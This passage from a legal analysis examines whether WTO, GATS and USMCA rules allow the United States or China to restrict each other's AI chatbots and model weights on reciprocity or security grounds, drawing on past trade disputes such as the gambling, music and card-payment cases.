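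The meaning of "unconditionally" is also disputed. *Belgian Family Allowances and the challenge of origin-based discrimination* (2005), by the trade lawyer Steve Charnovitz, examines whether the panel interpreted it correctly. On the panel's broad reading, a country may not attach any condition that depends on another country's policies. On a narrower reading, it may attach conditions as long as they do not put like products from some members at a disadvantage. The Appellate Body took roughly the narrower view in 2014, in a case about European restrictions on seal products. That may help a government that requires the same safety test of every AI supplier, but not one that demands reciprocity, because no Chinese company can meet a condition that only the Chinese government can fulfil. Countries moved from conditional to unconditional clauses mainly to get rid of such conditions.

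### Closed markets that break a promise and those that do not

Reciprocal bargaining remains lawful, and the preamble to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) encourages it. The United States could refuse to make new commitments on AI services until China makes some. But a country that refuses access on this basis has to refuse it to everyone. An American law closing the market to all foreign chatbots might respect MFN, but it would hurt French and Korean companies to put pressure on China.

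A country has a legal remedy against another's closed market only if the closure breaks a trade commitment. The United States, for example, can bring a case against China only if China has committed to admit a category of services that includes chatbots. Otherwise China may keep its market closed, much as a country may charge a high tariff that its trading partners have agreed to.

MFN is of little use to the United States here. It compares how a country treats one foreign country with how it treats another, so a country that shuts out every foreign chatbot complies with it. The Chinese authorities' instruction to uninstall Anthropic's models is more open to an MFN complaint because it names an American supplier, but the United States would still have to show that China left comparable models from other countries alone.

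GATS also allows a "non-violation" complaint. A country can argue that a measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably have expected from a commitment, even though the measure breaks no rule. The complaint must still rest on a commitment, and a country that loses does not have to withdraw its measure. Such complaints have seldom succeeded.

### Lawful ways to treat countries differently

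#### Listed exemptions

The exemptions that countries listed when they joined GATS are the clearest case of lawful reciprocity in services. Many of them let a country treat foreign suppliers the way those suppliers' governments treat its own. The United States has one for direct-to-home satellite television and digital satellite radio. The Federal Communications Commission has accordingly asked whether American satellites have "effective competitive opportunities" in a country before letting that country's satellites provide these services to Americans.

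A similar test for chatbots would give advocates of reciprocity what they want, but the American list does not mention AI or computer services. The United States could not now add them without a waiver, which requires the votes of three quarters of the members and, in practice, the agreement of all of them, including China.

#### Withdrawing a commitment

In 2007, after losing a case about online gambling, the United States used the right to withdraw a service commitment in return for compensating other members. Eight members, including the European Communities, India and Japan, then asked for talks on compensation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007).

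Withdrawal does not allow a country to single out China, because the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule still applies. The compensation must also be available to every member. The European Union's *EU Submission on WTO Reform* (2026) calls the comparable procedure for changing tariffs cumbersome and says it is designed in a way that preserves the status quo.

#### Agreements between willing countries

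Countries in a trade agreement may treat each other better than the MFN rule would otherwise allow. For goods, the agreement must remove barriers on "substantially all the trade" between them. For services, it must cover a substantial range of sectors. Neither kind of agreement may raise the overall barriers facing outsiders. The United States, Britain and Japan could therefore include AI in a broad agreement, but a pact confined to chatbots would not qualify. Even a broad agreement would let them favour each other but not take away access that Chinese companies already had.

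Some WTO members can also make agreements among themselves, known as plurilateral agreements. The parties to an open agreement, such as the Information Technology Agreement on tariffs, extend its benefits to every WTO member, while the parties to a closed one keep the benefits to themselves. A closed agreement on AI services would allow real reciprocity, but adding it to the WTO's rulebook requires consensus, so China could block it. *Mapping of WTO Reform Submissions* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental research body for developing countries, records that India has objected even to adding an agreement on making investment easier.

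#### Government purchasing

Governments have the most freedom to apply reciprocity in their own purchasing, because GATS exempts the services that ministries buy for their own use. The Agreement on Government Procurement is a closed plurilateral agreement, so its parties owe its benefits only to one another, and China is not a party. A government could decline to buy Chinese chatbots for its ministries simply because Chinese ministries do not buy chatbots from its country. The EU's International Procurement Instrument relies on this freedom.

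### Retaliation with permission

A country may close its market to one other member after winning a case against it. The losing country first gets a reasonable period to comply. If it does not comply and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner may ask the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, for permission to suspend concessions, which means withholding trade benefits it owes the loser. The body must grant permission within 30 days of the end of the period unless every member, including the winner, agrees to refuse. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators decide it, normally within 60 days, and the winner must wait for their decision.

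Retaliation must match the harm and end when the losing country complies. The winning country should first try to retaliate in the same sector, then in other sectors under the same agreement. It may retaliate under another agreement only if neither option is practicable or effective and the circumstances are serious enough. Lawyers call this cross-retaliation, and two small countries have tested it.

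After winning a case against the European Communities' rules on banana imports, Ecuador asked for permission to retaliate with measures worth 450 million dollars a year. In March 2000 arbitrators allowed 201.6 million. Tariffs on European machinery would have made production in Ecuador more expensive, so the arbitrators excluded investment goods and raw materials. They let Ecuador retaliate first against consumer goods and wholesale services, and make up any remaining amount by suspending protection for European sound recordings, designs and geographical names. Ecuador never used the permission, but having it helped the country negotiate a settlement in 2001.

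Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 that the United States kept out its online gambling companies. Antigua won and asked to suspend American intellectual property rights worth 3.4 billion dollars a year. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed the suspension but limited it to 21 million dollars a year. They reasoned that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races, and measured Antigua's loss against that limited opening. The Dispute Settlement Body gave permission in January 2013, almost ten years after the complaint. Antigua was still seeking a settlement years later.

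The gambling award suggests that an American complaint about chatbots might justify little retaliation. Even if China had broken a commitment, it might comply by approving foreign models that met its censorship rules. Arbitrators could then measure the American loss by what censored chatbots would have earned, which might be a small fraction of what OpenAI or Anthropic would earn in a fully open market. Cross-retaliation could still bring AI into a dispute about something else. A country that won a large case about goods, and could not retaliate effectively in goods, might get permission to exclude the loser's AI services.

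### Article 23 and the ruling on Section 301

Article 23 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules requires a member seeking redress for a breach of WTO rules to use the WTO's procedures. The member may not decide for itself that another member has broken the rules, or suspend concessions without permission.

The European Communities used Article 23 to challenge Section 301 of the US Trade Act, with 16 other members as third parties, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS152*. The statute gave the Trade Representative at most 18 months from the start of an investigation to decide whether another country was denying American rights under a trade agreement, but WTO proceedings could take longer. Dominica and Saint Lucia argued that the American deadlines took precedence over the WTO's procedures in practice. They cited US action against European goods in the bananas dispute while arbitrators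 were still at work. Canada pointed out that its own law allowed retaliation against WTO members only in accordance with the WTO agreement.

The WTO panel, whose report members adopted in January 2000, accepted much of the European argument. The statute did not require the Trade Representative to find a breach early, but the panel held that merely reserving the right to do so was on its face a violation. The panel still ruled for the United States, because the administration had promised Congress in 1994 to base any finding that another country had violated US rights on WTO rulings that members had adopted, and American lawyers had repeated the promise in the case. It added that its ruling would no longer hold if the United States abandoned the promise.

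The case concerned claims that a country has broken WTO rules, but Section 301 also covers foreign practices that are merely "unreasonable". Article 23 does not clearly stop the Trade Representative from deciding that China's treatment of American chatbots is unreasonable. However, if the United States responded with tariffs on Chinese cars or limits on Chinese AI services, those measures would still have to comply with MFN and with American commitments.

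In 2018 the United States used Section 301 to put tariffs on Chinese goods, mainly in response to China's policies on foreign technology. In September 2020 a WTO panel found that the tariffs breached the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule and exceeded the rates the United States had promised. It also rejected the American argument that the tariffs protected public morals. China's new power to take "corresponding measures" under its Foreign Trade Law has the same weakness, because it lets Beijing act without a WTO ruling.

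China has already lost a case of this kind. After the United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018, China raised its own tariffs on American goods. It argued that the American tariffs were emergency protection for an industry, which the WTO's rules on safeguards let trading partners counterbalance. A panel found the American tariffs unlawful in December 2022, but this did not excuse China's response, which a different panel found unlawful in August 2023, according to *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The second panel held that the United States had acted under the security exception, which gives other countries no right to counterbalance, and that China had breached MFN and its tariff promises.

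### Is the lawful route dead?

Supporters of reciprocity can reply that nobody can enforce any of this while the Appellate Body is empty. Both steel rulings and the ruling on the Section 301 tariffs were appealed to it, which left them unadopted. The winner cannot ask for permission to retaliate without an adopted ruling. CSIS concluded that members can keep breaking the rules without consequence.

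The route is partly open to countries that have agreed to settle appeals by arbitration. The EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement for this purpose in 2020. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped holders of technology patents from suing abroad. If China broke a commitment by excluding Mistral, the EU could obtain a final ruling against China.

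The United States has not joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It could still ask China to accept arbitration for a single case, as Turkey and the EU did in 2022 in a dispute over medicines. Its complaint that dispute settlement offers no remedy would be more persuasive if it had tried the alternatives and stopped blocking appointments to the Appellate Body.

A better objection is that WTO disputes are too slow. USTR argued in December 2025 that they take years and that the damage to jobs and factories is often irreversible by the time they end. This argument is stronger for AI, because a model can become obsolete within months. Even before the Appellate Body was paralysed, Antigua took almost a decade to get permission to retaliate.

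The EU and Brazil have adopted a compromise. An EU regulation of 2021 allows the Commission to retaliate if it wins before a panel and the other side refuses arbitration and appeals to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. Brazil passed a similar law in 2022. Both laws probably conflict with the text of Article 23, because they allow retaliation that the WTO has not authorised. But they require an independent panel to find a breach first, which Section 301 does not.

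None of these arguments justifies retaliating against a market that is lawfully closed. Some lawyers argue that a country deprived of a working court regains its older right under international law to respond to another country's breach. Even if that right survives, it applies only when there has been a breach. If China never promised to admit American chatbots, the United States would have had no remedy even with a working Appellate Body, so it has not lost one because the body is paralyzed.

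The paralysis matters more for the country whose products are shut out. If the United States banned Chinese chatbots on reciprocity grounds and blocked a panel ruling in China's favour by appealing, China would probably retaliate without WTO authorisation, as it did over steel tariffs. The legal rule would mainly make it harder for either government to persuade third countries that it was in the right.

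### The American case against unconditional MFN

The United States wants to change the MFN rule as well as work around it. USTR argued in a December 2025 paper that governments designed MFN for a time when they expected every country to adopt open, market-based policies. It said that this expectation failed and that some countries keep economic systems incompatible with WTO principles. MFN also discourages agreements, because two countries that want to cut tariffs for each other usually have to cut them for everyone.

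USTR's March 2026 paper adds that free riders, members that concede nothing under the Information Technology Agreement, gain as much from it as those that cut their tariffs. It also argues that MFN has few serious adherents left. Countries have made many preferential trade agreements, some of which omit large parts of their trade, and a 1979 decision lets rich countries give better terms to poor ones. The paper therefore proposes discussing whether MFN status should depend on a country's openness, fair competition and transparency, and whether members could amend or reinterpret the WTO agreement to allow this.

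The free-rider argument has some force in AI. Chinese developers can easily sell to Americans while Beijing approves no American model, and unconditional MFN gives China no reason to change that. The argument from exceptions is weaker. Members wrote each exception for a particular purpose and attached conditions to it, and none gives a general right to exclude a country because its market is closed. The 1979 decision is evidence against the argument, because it lets rich countries grant preferences without asking for anything in return.

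By discussing an amendment, the United States also comes close to conceding that the present text does not allow what it wants. An amendment would be very hard to obtain, because under the agreement that established the WTO, changes to the MFN clauses for goods and services take effect only when every member accepts them, which gives China a veto. Members can adopt an interpretation by a three-quarters majority, but they may not use one to avoid the amendment procedure.

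### What other members answered

The EU has moved part of the way towards the American position. In its January 2026 paper, it calls for reflection on how most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment relates to reciprocity and to each WTO member's openness. It also wants members to consider clubs whose benefits go only to participants. However, it notes that currencies, savings and domestic consumption cause some trade imbalances, and it insists on effective dispute settlement so that members do not have to act unilaterally.

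A later EU paper describes MFN as a cornerstone of predictable trade. According to Kanth (2026), in *WTO: US, EU, China clash over core rules*, it suggests reviewing the existing exceptions and making sectoral agreements that benefit only the countries that join. Such agreements would suit AI better than a general right to retaliate, since a country would gain access by accepting common obligations. They would still have to meet the consensus requirement.

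China opposes the change. Li Yongjie, its ambassador to the WTO, told members in March 2026 that MFN "shall remain the bedrock of the WTO" (Li 2026, *Interventions by Ambassador Li Yongjie*). China's commerce minister warned that dismantling it would bring "the law of the jungle", according to the Third World Network (2026), a research and advocacy group. China notes in its paper that 72 percent of world trade in goods still takes place on MFN terms, which is hard to reconcile with the American claim that the principle has largely lapsed.

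China also benefits from the MFN rule it defends, which protects Chinese suppliers from being singled out abroad but does not limit Chinese barriers that apply to all foreigners alike. The United States is right about this imbalance. But smaller countries benefit from MFN too, because they have little market access to withhold and would do badly if each country had to bargain for access separately.

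### The Yaoundé conference and its aftermath

The WTO's fourteenth ministerial conference, held in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026, ended without a general declaration or agreement on the main issues, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The conference left the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule unchanged.

The most visible failure was the lapse of a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which members had renewed repeatedly since 1998. The United States wanted to make it permanent but said it would accept an extension to the end of 2030. In *WTO General Council Meeting*, the American ambassador, Barloon (2026), reported that 164 members supported this compromise and two did not. After the moratorium lapsed, the United States and more than a dozen other members promised not to charge one another such duties, and the ambassador concluded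 that any future WTO negotiations would be plurilateral.

Members also failed to adopt a work programme on reform. In its *EU Statement at the General Council meeting, 6-7 May 2026* (2026), the European Union said it believed they had come very close. The United States called the draft flawed and said that adopting it would have harmed reform.

Talks resumed on four topics, including "foundational issues", which covers MFN. Kanth reported that in July Li urged members to be prudent on that topic and not to tweak the principles to "legitimize inconsistencies". In October members still disagreed about whether to revisit existing rules at all, according to the WTO (2026).

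Even plurilateral agreements remained contentious. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reported that in October the United States criticised the WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, for accepting the deposit of an e-commerce agreement among some members, while the EU defended her right to do so.

The separate talks on dispute settlement have hardly restarted. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) reports that members agreed in September that they needed to relearn the system's history. On 30 November Okonjo-Iweala said that progress across the WTO's negotiations was too slow, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028, so governments that restrict foreign AI before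 then will almost certainly do so under the unconditional rule.

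## Do trade commitments cover AI services?

Market access and national treatment obligations bind a country only in the service sectors it has listed, and governments wrote most of those lists in the early 1990s, without chatbots in mind. Apart from most-favoured-nation (MFN) claims, China's case against an American ban on Chinese chatbots therefore depends on which listed sector, if any, covers chatbots, as would any American case against China's filing system.

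### Three ways to classify a hosted model

Most governments based their schedules on W/120, a document the GATT secretariat circulated in July 1991. It divides services into broad sectors and more than 150 subsectors. Nearly every subsector has a number from the Central Product Classification (CPC), a United Nations catalogue that describes goods and services in more detail. Each service has only one place in the CPC, so a chatbot cannot be both a computer service and a telecommunications service.

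A hosted model could be a computer service, because it processes data (CPC 843). It could be a telecoms service, because W/120 also lists online data processing under telecommunications. Or it could be whatever service it performs, such as translation, legal advice or medical diagnosis.

Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on AI and trade law, gives good reasons not to classify AI services as telecommunications. Computation, not signal transmission, gives an AI system its character, and its supplier uses a network but doesn't provide one. If using a network were enough, every service sold online would be telecommunications.

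Choosing between the other two categories is harder. The CPC prefers a specific category to a general one, and it classifies a bundle of services by the part that gives the bundle its essential character. Chander applies these rules to a phone app that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous. Medical diagnosis is more specific than data processing, so a country that has opened data processing but not medicine may still keep the app out. The United States is in this position because it has made no commitment on doctors' services. China could challenge an American ban on Chinese diagnostic AI under MFN, but probably not under the other two duties.

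Chander argues that if a country has committed to open medical diagnosis to foreign suppliers, it should not be able to make foreign clinics use domestic AI, because such conditions would deprive the commitment of its value. A foreign clinic could then use its own AI as part of the diagnosis, even if the AI's developer had no right to sell the same software separately.

A general chatbot does not fit well into the specific service categories. One subscriber may use it to translate a lease, correct a spreadsheet and ask about a rash, and the supplier does not know in advance which service it is selling. Data processing is the most plausible category for it. Specialised products, such as a contract-drafting tool sold to law firms, are more likely to be classified under the service they perform.

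A government could also argue that a chatbot is a new service that no existing commitment covers. Soprana describes three tests that a WTO committee chairman set out in 1997. A service might count as new if the CPC does not list it, if the technology for it did not exist when countries made their commitments, or if nobody foresaw it. WTO members disagree about the idea of new services. The European Union and Australia have said that new ways of delivering a service do not make it new, while China has described cloud computing as a new service. The Appellate Body has treated the CPC as exhaustive, which leaves little room for China's view. But a panel could put an unfamiliar service in one of the residual "other" categories, where many countries have made no commitments.

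### What earlier cases decided about new technology

#### American online gambling

Antigua's gambling complaint concerned three US federal laws, the Wire Act, the Travel Act and the Illegal Gambling Business Act, which stopped its online casinos from taking bets from Americans. The United States had listed its limitations on cross-border supply of "other recreational services (except sporting)" as "None", but it argued that gambling was excluded as a sporting service.

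In 2005 the WTO Appellate Body rejected the United States' argument that excluding "sporting" from its commitment on recreational services also excluded gambling. Dictionaries disagree about whether "sporting" includes gambling, so the Appellate Body found the wording ambiguous and turned to W/120, the WTO's list of service sectors, and the CPC, the UN's product classification. The CPC puts gambling under other recreational services. The American schedule copied the headings of W/120, and earlier drafts had stated that the schedule and W/120 had the same coverage, so other governments could expect the commitment to include gambling.

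The United States also argued that the market access rules forbid numerical caps and that its laws contained no numbers. The Appellate Body replied that a total ban on a service that a country has promised to admit is a quota of zero. The panel had held that a promise on cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, including the internet. The United States did not properly appeal that finding, so the Appellate Body let it stand without examining it.

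#### Chinese music distribution

China had promised to let joint ventures between foreign and Chinese companies distribute sound recordings on the same terms as Chinese companies. But its regulations barred ventures with foreign investors from distributing music electronically. When the United States complained, China answered that it had meant only physical recordings. The first Chinese online music services appeared in the early 2000s, after the negotiations, and China said that a country wanting access to that market should negotiate for it.

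The Appellate Body ruled against China in December 2009, reasoning that schedules create continuing obligations of indefinite length and that "sound recording" and "distribution" are generic terms whose content may change over time. Peng concludes in *Data-Driven Platform as Service* that a commitment expands with technology unless it is tied to a particular one, and that nearly all service commitments are generic. Taiwan opened "cellular mobile phone services" in 2002, when its negotiators had 2G networks in mind, and that commitment now covers 5G.

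#### Chinese card payments

China had promised access for "all payment and money transmission services, including credit, charge and debit cards". Its rules required bank cards to carry the logo of China UnionPay, a Chinese payment network, and required payment terminals to accept those cards. According to vLex's *WTO Panel Rules Against China In Dispute Over Electronic Payment Services*, they also made UnionPay the sole supplier for some transactions involving Hong Kong and Macao. The American complaint raised the question of whether processing card payments, which is largely moving and checking data, counts as a payment service.

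The panel found that it did, because it treated the process as one integrated service and classified the whole instead of its parts. This supports classifying a diagnostic AI under medicine and a legal AI under law, even though both run on data processing.

The United States won less on market access. *China – Electronic Payment Services* (Hoekman and Meagher) reports that China's rules did not breach its market access commitments, because they placed no explicit limits on foreign entry, but did breach national treatment. The panel did find a market access breach in UnionPay's monopoly over the Hong Kong and Macao transactions. *WTO's Decision on China's Card Market Leaves Issues Unresolved* (Xie, 2012) notes that China also did not have to let foreign networks serve it from abroad, because it had not promised market access for cross-border supply. WTO members adopted the panel's report in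 August 2012 without an appeal (Delimatsis, 2012, *The WTO Outlaws the Privileges of the Chinese Payment Services Giant*).

#### How far the principle stretches

Lawyers call the principle behind these rulings technological neutrality. The term does not appear in GATS, and some scholars think tribunals have taken the idea too far. Peng warns that it could automatically extend every commitment to each new generation of technology. Soprana cites the objection that rulings then settle questions that governments never negotiated, and adds that members might respond by invoking exceptions more often.

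The objection is weak for AI translation, which gives a customer what a human translator would. It is stronger for a general chatbot, which resembles no single service the negotiators knew. The negotiators also placed unusually few limits on cross-border supply because they thought it hardly mattered. Peng reports that about 30 percent of market access commitments for cross-border supply have no limitations, compared with 15 percent for commercial presence.

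Neither the United States nor China has been consistent about whether trade commitments cover online services. The United States denied having promised to admit online gambling, then argued in a dispute with China over music that online distribution was only a new means of delivering an existing service. China argued the opposite in that dispute. But when the first Trump administration moved against TikTok and WeChat in 2020, China claimed that American commitments from 1994, including those on computer-related services, covered both apps. If China sued over an American chatbot ban, it would probably repeat its 2020 argument, and the United States would have to answer the argument it made in the music dispute.

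### What the United States, China and the EU promised

The United States' *Schedule of Specific Commitments* (1994) lists data processing under computer services, as does the 1994 schedule of the EU's predecessor. China's schedule dates from its entry into the WTO in 2001. The table gives the entries for cross-border supply.

| Schedule | Service listed | Market access | National treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
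| United States | Data processing services | "None" | "None" |
| European Union | Data processing services | "None" | "None" |
| China, under computer services | Data processing and tabulation; time-sharing | "None" | "None" |
| China, under telecommunications | Online information and/or data processing | "See mode 3" | "None" |

Under mode 3, commercial presence, China admits foreign telecommunications companies through joint ventures, in which they may hold "no more than 50 per cent". A chatbot classified as a computer service could therefore reach Chinese users from Oregon without a local partner, while one classified as telecommunications could not. The classification matters less in the United States and the EU, which also opened this type of telecommunications service to cross-border supply. States that joined the EU after 1994 brought their own schedules, so a dispute about one of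 them might depend on different wording.

The American schedule gives no CPC numbers. The *US Revised Services Offer* proposed adding them for computer services in later negotiations, which failed. The omission makes little difference after the gambling case, because a panel would read the American entry as if it followed W/120.

These entries give the United States a better claim against China than the American debate about reciprocity suggests. If a chatbot is data processing, China has promised to let Americans supply it. China could respond that chatbots are telecommunications, which would be consistent with its practice of licensing cloud services under telecommunications law. It could also argue that its schedule names particular kinds of data processing and that chatbots are not among them. Finally, it could argue that its filing system is not a ban, because it applies to everyone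 and doesn't limit the number of suppliers. The payments panel's insistence on explicit limits supports this last argument.

The United States could challenge the instruction to uninstall Anthropic's models under market access and national treatment as well as MFN.

### A reciprocity rule applied to a hosted model

Suppose the United States banned the sale to Americans of AI services from any country that bars American AI services, and officials decided that China does so. Moonshot could no longer sell Americans access to Kimi K3 on its Chinese servers, while France's Mistral could still sell its models. The rule restricts cross-border supply of a service, so GATS applies.

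Under the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule, China would have to show that Moonshot's service is "like" Mistral's and that the US rule treats it worse. Services are like if they compete. A panel may presume likeness when a rule distinguishes between services by origin alone, but the United States could argue that its rule does not, because it depends on what a government has done about American AI. It could cite Panama's case against Argentina over financial services. Argentina had imposed stricter rules on services from countries that would not exchange tax information. In 2016 the Appellate Body overturned the panel's finding that the services were like, because the panel had presumed likeness without establishing that origin alone explained the difference in treatment.

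The argument would help the United States little. China would only have to prove competition with evidence, and there is plenty, because American companies already choose between Chinese and other models for the same work. The Appellate Body also held in the Argentine case that a government's policy reasons are considered under the exceptions, not in deciding whether treatment is less favourable. The rule would therefore breach MFN.

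**Market access.** The American entry for data processing is "None", meaning no limits, and the rule reduces the number of Chinese suppliers to zero. The United States could argue that the total has no cap because suppliers from other countries remain free to enter. But the 1993 guidelines for writing schedules, which the Appellate Body relied on in the gambling case, give nationality requirements as an example of a zero quota. Many lawyers have criticised the gambling ruling. *A Gambling Paradox*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that a ban is not a quota if it applies regardless of origin, but that objection does not help a rule that selects suppliers by country.

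The drafters might avoid the market access problem by banning Americans from using Chinese chatbots instead of banning Chinese companies from selling them. The gambling panel held that four state laws directed at gamblers rather than casinos fell outside the parts of the market access rule that Antigua had invoked. Antigua appealed, but the Appellate Body did not decide the point because it found that Antigua had not properly made its case against the state laws. A ban on use would still breach the other two duties.

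**National treatment.** American chatbots compete with Kimi K3 and would stay on sale, so the rule treats a foreign service worse than a like domestic one. The entry here is also "None", so this is a breach too. The result would differ in a country that had written "None" under national treatment but "unbound" under market access, because the payments panel held that such a country may still impose the kinds of limit that the market access rule covers, even discriminatory ones.

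If a panel treated Kimi K3 as a service that the United States never listed, only the MFN breach would remain. The words "from a country" also leave a gap in the rule. If Moonshot served Americans from a data centre in Singapore, the service would come from Singapore, which does not bar American models. Extending the rule to companies with Chinese owners would close the gap, but the MFN problem would remain, because MFN protects suppliers as well as services and Moonshot is a Chinese supplier wherever its servers are.

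### The same rule applied to open weights

As written, the rule would not apply to an American company that runs Kimi K3's weights on its own machines, because no one in China sells the company a service. To cover that company, Congress would have to forbid Americans from running models developed in a country that bars American AI. This wider rule might breach US trade commitments, depending on how trade law classifies the weights.

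Trade law has never settled whether a file sent electronically is a good or a service. If Moonshot posted a hard drive containing the weights from Beijing to Seattle, GATT would cover the drive as a good, but a download does not pass through customs. Governments have argued about the question since the late 1990s, with the EU favouring services and the United States wanting to keep the more liberal GATT rules available. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that treating generative AI in general as a good is untenable. That seems right for a hosted model but is less obvious for weights, which are a finished file that the user can copy, store and run without the supplier, much like software on a disk.

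If weights are goods, China has a strong case that doesn't depend on scheduled commitments. GATT's national treatment rule covers laws that affect the use of imported products as well as their sale, so a ban on running Chinese weights would breach it if American weights that count as "like products" remained legal. The most-favored-nation rule would also forbid the ban as long as French weights stayed legal. If the government blocked the download itself, China could also invoke GATT's general prohibition on import bans.

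If weights are a service, China has to identify what service Moonshot supplies to Americans, and when. It could point to the download, since GATS defines supply to include distribution and delivery. That might cover a free file, but no case has decided this. Paid help with installing or adapting Kimi K3 is a safer basis for a claim. A ban on running the model would destroy the market for that help, and GATS covers measures that affect trade in services, not only those that regulate it directly. China's claim might then concern only a few support contracts, even though the ban removed a model used across the American economy.

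| Duty | Hosted Kimi K3 | Weights as a service | Weights as a good |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFN | Breach | Breach, if China can identify a service that Moonshot supplies | Breach |
| Market access | Breach, unless the rule targets users | Depends on how a panel classifies that service | GATT's prohibition on import bans applies instead |
| National treatment | Breach | Depends on the same classification | Breach |

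The wider rule, a ban on models developed in China, would also affect countries that admit American AI. For example, it would stop a French cloud company that runs Kimi K3 in Paris from selling access to Americans. The EU could then invoke the US commitment on data processing, because the panel in the US–Gambling case read a commitment as covering every service within its sector.

The United States could also cite a footnote to the market access rule, which excludes limits on "inputs" from the provision on the quantity of services. A model is arguably an input to the French company's service. But the footnote does not apply to the separate provision on the number of suppliers, so it would answer only part of the EU's claim.

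### Digital products in the US-Mexico-Canada agreement

Newer trade agreements avoid some of these difficulties. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, covers every service, including new ones, unless a country has reserved it. The United States (2023) reserved the right to apply "reciprocity measures" in satellite broadcasting, as it had under GATS, but it has no such reservation for AI.

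The USMCA's digital trade chapter also covers "digital products", which include computer programs, text and images produced for commercial sale or distribution that can be transmitted electronically. Article 19.4 forbids a party to treat another party's digital products less favourably than like products, whether domestic or from a third country. Model weights fit the definition fairly well, so a complainant need not settle whether they are goods or services. A developer that gives its weights away might have to show that it distributes them commercially.

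The Canadian trade lawyer Appleton (2026), in *The Off Switch*, tests the chapter by reversing the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and supposing that Canada shut down an American model on security grounds. If Canada left comparable Canadian or Mexican models running, it would breach Article 19.4, which has no public policy exception. If it framed the order as a limit on data crossing the border, Article 19.11 would apply. That article allows restrictions necessary for a legitimate public policy aim, provided that they do not discriminate arbitrarily or go further than needed. Appleton concludes that only Article 32.2, the agreement's security exception, could excuse a breach of Article 19.4.

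That conclusion doesn't account for Article 32.1, which brings three of the GATS general exceptions into the digital trade chapter. They cover measures necessary for public morals or public order, for health, and for enforcing laws on matters such as fraud, privacy and safety. Canada could therefore defend an even-handed ban on dangerous chatbots without relying on security grounds. Appleton's practical point still holds for a reciprocity rule, though, because none of the three exceptions covers a measure taken because a foreign market is closed.

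China is not a party to the USMCA and cannot use Article 19.4 to protect Qwen, but a Canadian company could. Article 19.4 protects products created in Canada or developed by Canadians, so a Toronto company that adapted Qwen for hospitals and sold the result to Americans could claim that its product was Canadian. An American ban on every model of Chinese origin would then expose the United States to a Canadian complaint. The United States could not block a USMCA panel's ruling by appealing it, as it can at the WTO, because the USMCA has no appeal stage.

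China's own trade agreements give foreign AI much less protection. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which links it with Japan, South Korea, Australia and others, has a chapter on electronic commerce but no rule against discriminating between digital products. In 2021 China applied to join the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, which has such a rule. Membership would require China to treat Canadian or Japanese models no less favourably than comparable Chinese ones, subject to the agreement's exceptions. American companies would gain no rights, because the United States withdrew from the original partnership in 2017.

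## What do the security exceptions allow, and who decides?

A restriction that breaches MFN or a scheduled commitment is still lawful if a security exception covers it. Governments wrote the first such exception into GATT in 1947, as Article XXI. They followed it closely when they drafted GATS Article XIV bis and Article 73 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) sets the three texts side by side.

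All three security exceptions begin "Nothing in this Agreement", so a valid security defence overrides every duty in that agreement, including MFN. Unlike the general exceptions, they do not forbid arbitrary discrimination between countries. A government that wants to exclude only one country's suppliers therefore has good reason to invoke a security exception.

### The text of the two articles

| Subject | GATT Article XXI | GATS Article XIV bis |
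|---|---|---|
| Information | A country may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests | Same |
| Nuclear materials | Fissionable materials and their sources | Fissionable and fusionable materials and their sources |
| Military supply | Trade in arms, and in other goods meant directly or indirectly for a military establishment | Services meant directly or indirectly to provision a military establishment |
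| War or emergency | Action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" | Same |
| UN Charter | Action to meet Charter obligations on international peace and security | Same |

The information clause would let a government defend a ban without handing over its intelligence reports. But a country that pleads an exception normally has to prove that the exception applies, so it might lose the case if it keeps its evidence secret. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* (Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, 2024) reports that no panel has settled how the right to withhold information affects the burden of proof.

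The clauses on nuclear materials, military supply and emergencies share an introduction, which protects action that a country "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The nuclear clause would cover a ban on uranium exports. The military supply clause covers trade in weapons, and in other goods such as boots or fuel if the trade serves an army. The version for services omits weapons because they are goods, but it would cover a contract to run an army's payroll. Neither the nuclear clause nor the military supply clause requires a war or a crisis.

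The emergency clause, by contrast, can cover any type of product, including ordinary goods such as cheese, but only while the war or emergency lasts.

The UN Charter clause covers measures such as sanctions ordered by the Security Council. It omits the words "it considers", so a country cannot simply assert that the Charter requires its measures.

Unlike GATT Article XXI, GATS requires a government to inform the WTO's Council for Trade in Services, as fully as possible, when it takes or ends a measure under any of these clauses except the one on information.

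Every ruling so far has concerned the emergency clause, and none has concerned services. A panel would probably read the GATS clause the same way, because the wording is identical. The main legal question is how much the words "it considers" let the country taking the action decide for itself. They might cover only whether the action is necessary, or also what the country's essential security interests are, or even whether an emergency exists.

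### Russia's limits on Ukrainian transit (2019)

From January 2016, Russia let Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan cross its territory by road or rail only if they entered from Belarus, with identification seals and registration cards. It later applied the same rule to goods bound for Kyrgyzstan. In July it banned the transit of many goods. Ukraine complained to the WTO that September.

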